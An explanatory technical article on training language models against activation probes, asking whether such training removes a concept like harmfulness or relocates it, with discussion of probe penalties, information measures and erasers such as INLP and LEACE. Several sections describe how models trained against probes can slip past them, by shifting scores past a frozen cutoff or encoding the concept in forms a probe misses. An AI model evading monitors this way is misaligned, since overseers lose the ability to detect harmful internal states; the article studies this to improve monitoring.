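# Does training a model against a probe remove a concept or move it elsewhere in the representation?

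## Probes, and what it is to train a model against one

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text or an image from the internal activity of a neural network processing it. Researchers have used probes for about ten years to learn what information a network holds and at which stage of its computation. More recently, they have begun to train models against probes. A developer chooses a property that the model should not show, such as harmfulness, and adjusts the model until the probe's score for that property falls. The network may then have stopped representing harmfulness, or it may still represent it in a form that this probe no longer detects. The difference matters because developers also want to use probes to monitor finished models, and a low score is reassuring only if the probe still works.

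### What a probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds one vector per token, called the token's activation at that layer. This vector is typically several thousand numbers long, according to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026). Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so anything added to an activation at one layer carries forward into all the later ones, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains.

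A concept, in this literature, is any property of the input or output that someone can label. Take "this answer is harmful". To build a probe for it, a researcher collects labelled answers, runs them through the model, records the activations at one layer and fits a classifier to them. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, used 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers and gave every token the label of the answer it came from. Their linear probe computes a weighted sum,

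$$z(h) = w^\top h + b,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ a vector of weights and $b$ a constant. A score above zero means "harmful". Geometrically, the probe cuts the space of activations in two with a flat boundary, and $w$ points straight across it. A nonlinear probe first transforms the activation and then takes the weighted sum. Libon and colleagues use $\phi(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Eh + e)$, with a matrix $E$, a vector $e$, and a function ReLU that replaces negative numbers with zero. The boundary can then bend, so such a probe could, for instance, tell a cluster of harmless answers from harmful ones that surround it on all sides.

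Linear probes go back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who used them in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what the middle layers of a network contribute. They found that classes became easier to separate linearly with depth. Many studies on language followed, testing whether a layer's activations reveal syntactic categories or sentence length. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, credit this work with a rich catalogue of what activations contain, but warn that care is still needed in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network. A probe may easily detect harmfulness at a layer where that signal has no effect on the model's output.

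A simpler way to find a direction for a concept is to subtract the average activation of the harmless answers from that of the harmful ones. This vector, the difference of means, may not point the same way as a probe's weights. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $c + n$ and $n$, where $c$ is $+1$ for harmful answers and $-1$ for harmless ones, and $n$ is something unrelated that averages zero in both classes. The difference of means is $(2, 0)$, since $n$ averages out. The best probe has weights $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels $n$ and leaves $c$ exactly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that, under suitable controls, the difference of means estimates how activations change with the concept, while a probe may use a different direction because that direction detects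 the concept more accurately.

In a space with so many dimensions, quite different directions can detect a concept about equally well, so the probe a developer trains against is only one of many that could detect it. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fitted ten linear probes for toxicity, each on its own 500 examples. The average cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors was 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

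Most of these studies grade a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Medical statisticians use the same measure for diagnostic tests, where it is the chance that a randomly drawn sick person scores higher than a randomly drawn healthy one (Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki, 2024, *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*). For a probe, it is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful answer scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. A value of 1.0 means every harmful answer scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 is guessing. The AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it doesn't depend on a cutoff and doesn't change under any transformation that keeps the scores in order. Such a transformation can change accuracy at a fixed cutoff.

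### The probe in the training objective

Training a network means adjusting its parameters, written $\theta$, so as to lower a number called the loss. Training against a probe adds a term to that number. In the notation of Fel and colleagues,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda\,\omega(\theta).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the loss for the task the model should learn, $\omega$ is a penalty computed from the probe's score, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty. A finite $\lambda$ does not guarantee that $\omega$ ends up low, because training trades off the two terms.

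Wehner and Fritz wanted a model to learn from toxic internet comments without becoming more toxic itself. Their task loss is the ordinary one for predicting text, and their penalty is the probability of toxicity that the probe assigns:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(h), \qquad p_{\text{probe}}(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z(h)}}.$$

They read $h$ at layer 20 of Gemma-3-1B, a small language model from Google, averaged it over the tokens in each training batch, and settled on $\lambda = 1$.

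Libon and colleagues use a hinge penalty instead. For a single probe, they average

$$\max(0,\; 1 + z(h_t))$$

over the tokens $t$ of answers that the model has just written. The penalty is zero once a token's score is at or below $-1$, a full unit inside the harmless side, and it grows in a straight line above that. The two shapes push differently. Above $-1$ the hinge has a slope of 1 everywhere, so a token with a score of $+5$ gets as strong a push as one at the boundary. The slope of the probability penalty is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when the score is zero and has shrunk to about 0.007 at $+5$ or $-5$. An activation that the probe finds flagrantly toxic therefore gets almost no push at all.

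Neither formula contains a label. Libon and colleagues sample both harmful and benign prompts, and the penalty lowers the scores of answers to both. It has no term to keep the scores of harmless answers from falling.

A model trained only to lower the probe penalty could drift into gibberish, so most methods add something that keeps it close to the original model. Libon and colleagues use the objective $\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$, with no separate task loss. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token predictions have moved from the original model's on ordinary, benign instructions. In the harmfulness runs, the weight $\beta$ was 16 for Mistral 7B and 4 for Llama 3 8B. The KL term compares only predictions, so activations in the middle of the network can change as long as later layers turn them into nearly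 the same predictions.

### Frozen or updated, attached or detached

A developer has to decide whether to update the probe as the model changes. In the frozen regime, the probe stays as it was at the start. In the updated regime, Libon and colleagues run the same labelled answers through the current model after each training step and continue fitting the probe on the new activations. They also tried retraining the probe from scratch each time.

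A frozen probe can degrade even when the model isn't trained against it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked probes on a model during reinforcement learning on a coding reward, without using the probes in training. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting could therefore repair about half of the frozen probe's decline. As noted in the paper, the comparison cannot distinguish a rotation of the representation from a real loss of information.

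Refitting the probe restores its signal but also changes the pressure on the model. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), interpretability researcher Neel Nanda guessed that regularly retraining the probe is more worrying than freezing it. He reasoned that a new probe might still work after training against a frozen one, whereas a model trained to evade repeatedly refitted probes may end up hard to probe at all. He offered this as an intuition that needs testing.

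The other decision concerns how the score reaches the model's parameters. If the score is attached, training differentiates through the probe and into the activations it reads. If it is detached, the score is merely a number, a mark out of ten for an answer, and training makes answers with bad marks less likely. Fel and colleagues show what separates the two by writing out the gradient of the penalty, the direction in which training moves the parameters. For an answer $\tau$ to a prompt $x$ with a single score $z$, it simplifies to

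$$\nabla_\theta\,\omega = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[\rho'(z)\,\nabla_\theta z\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives this answer and $\rho$ turns the score into a penalty. This is the product rule at work, because the expected penalty is a sum of probabilities times penalties. Say a model gives a harmful answer half the time, with a score of $+3$ and so a hinge penalty of 4, and otherwise a harmless answer with penalty 0. The expected penalty is 2. Training can halve it by making the harmful answer half as frequent, and the first term does that. It can also halve it by bringing the score of the very same answer down to $+1$, with the answer as frequent as before. That is the second term, and detaching the score deletes it.

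The supervised method of Wehner and Fritz has only the second term. The text in each batch is fixed in advance, so the penalty can fall only if the model represents that text differently. Libon and colleagues let the model write its own answers, but then backpropagate through the scores of those answers. Fel and colleagues list this method among those that keep both terms, but the objective Libon and colleagues describe has no policy-gradient term (the first term).

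Detached scores have been in use slightly longer. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, combined a probe's score for flattery with an existing reward. Their probe read the activations of the reward model, a separate network that grades answers. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes on the base model to reward a model for retracting or correcting its own false claims. Wehner and Fritz, in a second method, used the probe only before training. The original model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the responses that the probe scored as least and most toxic became the preferred and rejected examples.

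Even with detaching, if the probe reads the model in training, every update changes the model's activations and therefore the scores, as Fel and colleagues note. A developer can prevent this by having a model that is not in training read the answers, either a frozen copy of the starting model or a different model. If the probe is frozen too, a given text always gets the same score.

### A low score and an unreadable concept

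All the penalties above reward a low score, but a concept can remain fully readable even when the scores are low. An example with four answers, two harmful and two harmless, each with one score, shows this.

| | Harmful answers | Harmless answers | Mean hinge penalty | Mean probability penalty | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +3, +1 | −1, −3 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| After a shift of −4 | −1, −3 | −5, −7 | 0 | 0.08 | 1.0 |
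| Classes merged | +3, −1 | +3, −1 | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.5 |

In the second row, every score has dropped by 4. The hinge penalty is now zero, and the old cutoff at zero classifies both harmful answers as harmless. But the scores still rank the answers perfectly, and a new cutoff at −4 classifies all four correctly. The network can produce this shift just by adding one constant vector to every activation, and a later layer could in principle subtract it. In the third row, by contrast, the scores carry no information about harmfulness, yet both penalties are higher than at the start.

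Shifts of this kind occur in real models. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a frozen probe that uses a cutoff of zero to distinguish problems a model can derive an answer to from problems it cannot. Across ten runs, the mean score after reinforcement learning was between +22 and +27 for derivable problems and between +2 and +13 for the others. Both means were therefore on the "derivable" side of the cutoff, although the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99. When the probe was included in the loss, Libon and colleagues saw harmful and harmless answers both move past a frozen boundary, and Wehner and Fritz suspect the same happened in their own runs.

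Unreadability takes a different objective. In adversarial training, a second classifier with parameters $\psi$ keeps learning to predict the concept from the activations, and the model trains to make it fail:

$$\min_\theta \max_\psi \; \big[\mathcal{R}(\theta) - \lambda\, C(\theta,\psi)\big],$$

where $C$ is the classifier's error on labelled examples. A uniform shift gains the model nothing here, since the classifier moves its constant $b$ by the same amount and is as accurate as before. Erasers, which are transformations that strip a concept out of activations directly, share this target; one of them, LEACE, works by making the class averages equal.

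Constantly refitting the probe cancels a shift, as such an adversary does, but the objective still does not require the model to remove the concept. Libon and colleagues refit their probe on a fixed set of labelled answers and apply the penalty to answers the model has just written. A model can therefore bring the penalty to zero by no longer writing harmful answers, while the labelled answers stay as separable as before.

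Suppose a developer trains a model against a harmfulness probe and the probe's score drops to zero. Harmfulness has been removed if harmful and harmless answers have merged at that layer, so that no probe of a specified kind can tell them apart. It has been relocated if a different probe at the same layer can still detect it in another direction or form. Or all the scores may have fallen by the same amount, in which case the old probe only needs a new cutoff. The score can be equally low in all three cases, so telling them apart requires another measurement.

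## What it means to remove a concept

A developer who says that training removed harmfulness from a model could mean any of four things, and each can be true while another is false. The activations may be statistically independent of harmfulness, so nobody could learn anything about it from them. Harmfulness may be unreadable to some class of readers, where a reader is any classifier that takes activations as input, such as a probe. The model's output may no longer depend on harmfulness. Or the model may have stopped writing harmful text, whatever happens inside it.

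| Claim | A case where it is true | What is false in the same case |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | A broken chatbot insults the user after every prompt. "This answer is hostile" is always true, so an activation has nothing to reveal about it. | Absence from behaviour: every answer is hostile. |
| Unreadability by a class of readers | An eraser has altered the activations, and linear probes can only guess whether a photograph shows land or water. | Independence: a nonlinear probe still gets it right. |
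| Non-reliance | A model that screens résumés represents the applicant's gender but gives the same score either way. | Unreadability: a probe can detect the gender. |
| Absence from behaviour | A chatbot refuses harmful requests and writes nothing harmful. | Non-reliance: whether it refuses depends on whether the request is harmful. |

The last three cases come from Fel and colleagues.

### Statistical independence

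Independence demands the most of the activations. The usual measure is mutual information,

$$I(h;c) = H(c) - H(c \mid h),$$

where $H(c)$ is the entropy of the concept, meaning the uncertainty about it in bits, and $H(c \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the activation $h$ and unlimited computing power. A concept that is present half the time has an entropy of one bit. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as $I(h;c) = 0$. For a finite set of activations, each belonging to a single value of the concept, the paper proves that perfect erasure is possible whenever there are more activations than values.

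Erasing a concept perfectly also limits how much other information the activation can retain. Identifying one of eight equally common texts takes three bits. If four of the texts are harmful and four are harmless, harmfulness accounts for one of those bits, so at most two can survive erasure. An eraser can reach this limit by pairing each harmful text with a different harmless one and giving both the same activation. Replacing every activation with random numbers also erases harmfulness perfectly, but it keeps no information about the text.

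Removing a concept destroys more of the other information in a representation when other features correlate with the concept. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a language model that uses only two verb forms, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" the other 30%. The concept to remove is the verb's number, singular or plural. Suppose an eraser removes the direction that encodes number but leaves the one that encodes the lemma, the verb's dictionary form. The lemma alone still provides all 0.88 bits of information about number, because "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. To reduce this to zero, the eraser has to remove the lemma as well. Similarly, if texts about explosives are harmful more often than other texts, an activation that is independent of harmfulness could not reveal that a text is about explosives.

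An ordinary network has no step that deliberately pairs texts up like this. Each layer computes a function of the text, and a function cannot add information about its input. This is the data processing inequality: for any function $t$ of a text $x$,

$$I(t(x);c) \le I(x;c).$$

The inequality puts an upper limit on how much information an activation carries about harmfulness, but no lower limit. If a network gives every text its own activation, someone with unlimited computing power could work out which text produced a given activation and then judge whether that text is harmful, so the activation would carry exactly as much information about harmfulness as the text does.

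### Different prompts, different activations

Language models seem to give every prompt its own activation. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, any two different prompts produce different final-layer activations at their last token with probability one. The proof covers decoder-only transformers, the standard design for models that generate text, with at least one attention head per block, a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length. All the model's components must be real-analytic, which means that near any point a power series describes them exactly. The probability is over the initial parameters, which are drawn at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. The result still holds after training by gradient descent for a finite number of steps with step sizes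 between 0 and 1.

In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. They construct one parameter setting where the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first case. A random initialisation will therefore almost surely give the two prompts different activations. A step of gradient descent cannot turn a region with volume into a set without any, so training doesn't make the activations identical either.

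They also looked for collisions in six real models and found none among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. The closest pair in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, and the collision threshold was one millionth. For two smaller models, they took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions. Their algorithm SIPIT turns activations back into text. It works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the stored activation. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, in 28 seconds on average. SIPIT needs the activations at every position of one layer. Recovering a prompt from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but the paper offers no efficient method.

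The guarantee has limits. An engineer can force a collision by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding, the vector with which a token enters the network. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision models as an open problem. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), von Strauss extends the result to each layer separately and to other smooth optimisers, but excludes training that clips gradients or updates parameters at low precision, both common practices. Rounding activations can also cause collisions between prompts. Von Strauss found none at 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, not the activations.

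Training against a probe changes little about whether different prompts produce different activations. The extended argument requires the loss to have continuous second derivatives, but it doesn't depend on what the loss rewards. Wehner and Fritz's probability penalty meets this requirement. Libon and colleagues' hinge penalty strictly does not, because it has a kink at −1, but the kink is unlikely to make two prompts produce the same activations. Even erasing a whole direction from the activations makes two of them identical only if they differed along that direction alone.

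A trained language model's representation will therefore almost never be independent of a concept that its prompt determines. If "removed" meant zero mutual information, almost no experiment on a language model could find removal. Mutual information also doesn't depend on the distance between representations. Suppose training moved the representations of all harmful and harmless texts into one tiny cloud, with gaps of a millionth between points. Their mutual information with harmfulness would be the same as before, although for most purposes the distinction would have vanished. A useful definition of removal has to specify what is used to read the concept from the representation, such as a linear probe.

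### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from intercepted messages in cipher. By the standard measure, such messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To an analyst without the key, they are noise. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a class $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers and measure only what the best of them can extract:

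$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to c) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(c) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(c \mid h), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(c \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[h](c)\big].$$

Here $f[h](c)$ is the probability that reader $f$ assigns to the correct label when given the activation, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(c)$ is the uncertainty for readers without the activation. If half of all answers are harmful, that uncertainty is one bit. If the best linear probe always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the remaining uncertainty is $-\log_2 0.9$, or 0.15 bits, so the usable information for linear readers is 0.85 bits. If no linear probe can do better than 50:50, the usable information is zero.

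When $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For smaller classes, it can violate the data processing inequality. Decrypting a message, for example, adds no information in the standard sense but makes much more of it usable. A network's layers similarly make information easier to use, which is why Alain and Bengio found classes easier to separate linearly at greater depth, although no layer adds information about the input. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) extends this idea by distinguishing between the structure in data that an observer with limited computing power can learn and content that only looks random to that observer, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator.

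In practice, a probe can extract less information than a representation contains. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, compared the language model BERT, whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. If every BERT vector is unique, it identifies its word, so BERT must carry at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText. Yet in six of eleven languages, their neural probes extracted slightly less from BERT. In Turkish, the shortfall was 4.2% of the total uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these shortfalls to limited training data, which gave the probes too few examples to learn to extract the information.

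A concept is guarded when the activations contain no usable information about it. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) say that a transformation guards a concept against a class of readers if the usable information $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ falls below a small threshold $\varepsilon$. *LEACE* (2023) uses a slightly more general definition, in which no reader in the class can predict the concept from the activations better than a constant guess. For linear readers, this is equivalent to every class having the same average activation, which the LEACE eraser ensures. An experiment can test whether a concept has been removed in this sense, provided the claim names the layer and the class of readers.

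Whether a concept counts as removed can depend heavily on the class of probes considered. For example, if a layer reordered the coordinates of every activation using the same permutation, the original probe would apply its weights to the wrong numbers and fail. But a new linear probe trained on the reordered activations would work as well as the original did, because it needs only the old weights in the new order.

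Now suppose the permutation acts on the texts themselves, so that the layer represents each possible text by the activation that used to belong to some other text, chosen at random and then fixed. No two texts share an activation, so the mutual information with harmfulness does not change. But the activations of harmful and harmless texts are now mixed without any pattern, and undoing the scrambling would require the complete table of substitutions. A probe of ordinary size could at best memorise its training examples, and it would be guessing on new texts.

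### Is relocation trivial?

If different texts always have different activations, some reader can always recover the concept. The claim that a concept has moved would then seem trivial, because whenever a probe stopped working, one could say the concept had moved to wherever a stronger reader finds it, and no experiment could show otherwise. One could build such a reader by reconstructing the prompt from a model's activations with SIPIT and asking another language model whether the prompt is harmful. Pimentel and colleagues raised a version of this objection against probing in general. They proved that, if BERT's vectors are unique, they contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore teach us only about the language, not about the network.

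The objection is correct for a probe of unlimited power, but the model has limited power to use its own activations. The information in a layer can affect the output only through the layers above it, which have a fixed size and fixed weights. Pimentel and colleagues concede a related point, that simple probes may reveal whether information has a structure that can be exploited by whatever uses the vectors later. In a trained network, the layers above use the vectors, so a probe's power should be compared with theirs.

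If a reader much stronger than the later layers recovers the concept, this may not be evidence that the model can use it. A judge that reconstructs the whole prompt is such a reader. With the table of substitutions, it would recover harmfulness from the layer with scrambled texts, even if the rest of the model lacked the table and could not use harmfulness at all.

A small probe that succeeds where the original one failed is much more informative, because the layers above could plausibly do the same computation, and sometimes they have been observed doing so. Fel and colleagues trained DINOv2, a vision model, on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, while using LEACE to erase information about the background at layer 9. At that layer, the original direction for the background had an AUROC of 0.44 and a fresh linear probe 0.59, both close to guessing,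 but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear detection of the background had recovered. The model's own layers had turned the information back into a form that linear probes can read, which is relocation in a nontrivial sense.

A probe's failure to find a concept is most informative when the probe is more powerful than the part of the model above the layer it reads. *LEACE* states that if no probe in a class can beat a constant guess, the model cannot use the concept either, as long as the class is expressive enough relative to the model. Fel and colleagues apply this to the last layer of DINOv2, which has only a small classifier above it. Their nonlinear probe has more capacity than that classifier, so where the probe finds no trace of the background, they conclude that the classifier has no background information to use.

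A model's later layers can recover a concept in sequence even if none of them could recover it alone. In an example adapted from Ravfogel and colleagues, activations form four clusters at the corners of a square, with harmful answers in two opposite corners. No straight line separates harmful from harmless answers. But a four-class softmax classifier, which picks the largest of four weighted sums, can identify the corner, and the corner determines whether the answer is harmful. The final step of a language model is also a softmax classifier, with one class for each token in the vocabulary. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a downstream classifier with only two classes does not leak a linearly erased concept, under certain assumptions, but one with more classes can leak nearly all of it. Earlier work had assumed that a softmax step could not recover such a concept because its weighted sums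 are linear.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one for two further reasons. First, usable information is defined by the best reader in a class, but an experimenter has only a probe fitted to a limited number of examples. A successful probe shows that the information is usable, but when a probe fails, a better-fitted one of the same kind might still succeed. Second, a probe usually reads one token's activation, while attention lets later layers combine many, so a concept that is unreadable at the last token may still reach the output from an earlier one.

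### Encoding, reliance and expression

The question so far has been whether a layer encodes a concept, but answering it doesn't establish whether the model uses that concept. Fel and colleagues distinguish between rules a developer may want to impose about reliance, which limit what the model bases its output on, and rules about expression, which limit what the output contains. They also use "expression" to refer to the contents of activations.

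The résumé screener must not rely on the applicant's gender, though its activations may encode it. The model satisfies this rule if it would give the same score to an otherwise identical applicant of another gender. An outside judge can see that a résumé mentions gender, but not whether the score depends on it. Testing that requires changing the gender, in the input or in the activations, and checking whether the score changes.

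Fel and colleagues turn this test into a penalty. Let $s(h)$ be the score that the rest of the model computes from an activation and $v$ a direction of length 1 for the unwanted concept. The simplest version of the penalty is

$$\omega = \mathbb{E}\big[\langle \nabla s(h), v \rangle^2\big],$$

which is zero when a small step along $v$ leaves the score unchanged. They tested it on a version of Waterbirds where every landbird in the training set appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so that the labels gave the model no reason to prefer the bird to the background. After ordinary training, accuracy was 51.6% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. With the various reliance penalties at the last layer, it was between 93% and 97.7%. Under the simple penalty above, the original direction still detected the background with an AUROC near 1.0. The classifier had largely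 stopped using the background, but the network encoded it as clearly as before.

A chatbot that refuses harmful requests must use harmfulness to decide when to refuse, without expressing it in what it writes. If its activations were independent of whether a request is harmful, it could not refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones. A developer who wants safe answers may therefore not want to remove harmfulness from the activations. Fel and colleagues point out another way expression can differ from encoding, which is that a model can encode the correct answer to a question and still write a wrong one.

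### Five levels of reader

To make claims about readability comparable, Fel and colleagues rank readers by how much of the original probe each of them changes.

| Level | Reader | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged | The old probe still works on the trained model. |
| 2 | A fresh linear probe at the same layer | The layer encodes the concept in a linear form. |
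| 3 | A fresh nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer encodes the concept, perhaps in a form that linear probes miss. |
| 4 | A probe at another layer of the same model | The model encodes the concept somewhere. |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output | The text or image reveals the concept. |

In the table, a concept has been relocated when readers fail at level 1 but succeed at level 2 or 3. In the LEACE run on Waterbirds, readers failed at levels 1 and 2 and succeeded at level 3, so the result counts as removal if we consider only linear readers and as relocation if we also consider nonlinear ones.

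Suppose all three readers fail at one layer, but a probe succeeds at another. If the probe succeeds at an earlier layer, the network may have discarded the concept between the two. If it succeeds at a later layer, either the nonlinear probe was too weak to detect information that the next layers extracted, or the concept arrived from other tokens through attention. A later layer computes its activations from those below and cannot add information about the input.

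Fel and colleagues note that success at level 5 is no evidence about the trained model's activations. A separate model can recognise a harmful answer whatever the trained model encodes. The charge of triviality is correct only at this level, though a developer who just wants to catch harmful answers may need no more than a separate model.

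## What linear erasure guarantees and what it leaves behind

An eraser changes a network's activations but not its parameters, so the network cannot adapt. Applying the same rule to every activation also cannot add information about a concept, so any trace of the concept that a probe finds after erasure must have been there before. In the terms of the last section, such a trace counts as relocation, but nothing has moved, since the network already encoded the concept in more than one way.

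### Projecting out one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced an eraser called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It begins with an ordinary linear probe for the concept. The probe's score depends on an activation $h$ only through the component of $h$ along the weight vector $w$, so deleting that component gives every activation the same score:

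$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

This is a projection onto the nullspace of $w$, the set of vectors whose dot product with $w$ is zero. INLP then fits a new probe on the projected activations, projects out its direction, and repeats this until a new probe does no better than always predicting the most common class. For a concept with two classes, each round removes one dimension.

The two-coordinate activation $(c+n,\ n)$ from the first section shows why one round of projection is often not enough. Here $c$ is $+1$ for harmful answers and $-1$ for harmless ones, and $n$ is something unrelated. Suppose the first probe has weights $(1,-1)$, which recover $c$ exactly. Projecting out that direction leaves only the part of the activation along $(1,1)$, which is proportional to $c+2n$. Its average still differs between harmful and harmless answers, so a second probe can partly recover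 $c$. Projecting out the second direction removes the rest of the activation, including $n$.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on gender in GloVe, a set of English word vectors. They labelled words as male-biased, female-biased or neutral by their position along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Before erasure, a linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%. Removing ten of the learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions from hand-picked pairs such as "woman" and "man" lowered it only to 80.7%.

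Then they trained a small nonlinear network with one hidden layer on the same erased vectors, and it recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. They add in a footnote that a nonlinear support vector machine, which compares vectors by their distance, scored at chance. Someone who had tried only the support vector machine would have concluded that the erasure had removed gender.

Projection also deletes any other information that lies along the directions it removes. When Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to erase gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, accuracy at predicting the subject's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The loss was larger when the erased concept was correlated with the task. In tweets balanced for race within each sentiment, erasing race lowered accuracy at predicting sentiment from 76% to 75%. With an 80:20 imbalance, accuracy fell from 84% to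 67%.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) measured how much erasing a concept damages BERT's word predictions. INLP needed 779 projections to erase the grammatical relations between words. BERT has only 768 dimensions, so some of the projections must have overlapped. BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 9%, but the same number of random projections lowered it to 5%, so the fall doesn't show whether BERT needs grammatical relations. LEACE erased them with 41 projections and left accuracy at 87%, compared with 94% after 41 random projections.

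A much simpler method avoids most of this damage. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaced 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along a direction computed from the class averages. Linear classifiers recovered about as little gender information as after INLP, and the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words changed less.

### Why equal averages are enough

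The theorem in *LEACE* explains why one projection can suffice. Let $c$ be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, let $p$ be the share of examples with the concept, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average activations of the two classes. Three conditions are then equivalent:

- The activations linearly guard the concept: no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any loss that is convex in the probe's prediction.
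- The class averages are equal, $\mu_1 = \mu_0$.
- Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

A loss is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The hinge loss and cross-entropy, the usual loss for fitting a probe, are both convex. The second and third conditions are the same by simple algebra, since

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h,c) = p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

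The step from equal averages to guardedness uses Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Apply it to the predictions of a linear probe within one class:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(w^\top h + b,\ c)\mid c\big] \;\ge\; L(w^\top \mu_c + b,\ c).$$

In words, replacing every activation with its class average never increases the probe's loss. If both classes have the same average $\mu$, the right-hand side is the loss from predicting the constant $w^\top\mu+b$ for every input. So no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess.

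The converse holds because a probe that starts at the best constant guess can improve unless the two means are equal. Under cross-entropy, the gradient of its loss with respect to $w$ at that point is $-p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, so when the means differ, a small step along $\mu_1-\mu_0$ lowers the loss.

The proof uses linearity only once, to replace the average of $w^\top h$ with $w^\top$ times the average of $h$. The theorem therefore does not cover nonlinear probes. A nonlinear probe first computes some $\phi(h)$, and the average of $\phi(h)$ can differ between the classes even when the average of $h$ does not.

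The LEACE eraser makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The whitening matrix $W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$ rescales the activations so that they have variance one in every direction in which they vary. The superscript $+$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which undoes a matrix as far as possible. $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $W\Sigma_{hc}$, and $\Sigma_{hc}$ contains the covariances between the activation's coordinates and the labels. The formula centres and whitens an activation, isolates the component that correlates with the concept, reverses the whitening and subtracts the result from the original activation.

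With two classes and $\delta = \mu_1-\mu_0$, the formula simplifies to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{+}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{+}\delta}\;\delta.$$

The vector $\Sigma^{+}\delta$ points along the weights of the least-squares linear probe. LEACE measures the concept with that probe and then subtracts the matching multiple of the difference of means. For the activation $(c+n,\ n)$, it subtracts $c$ from the first coordinate, which leaves $(n,\ n)$. This removes the concept and keeps $n$, whereas INLP removed both.

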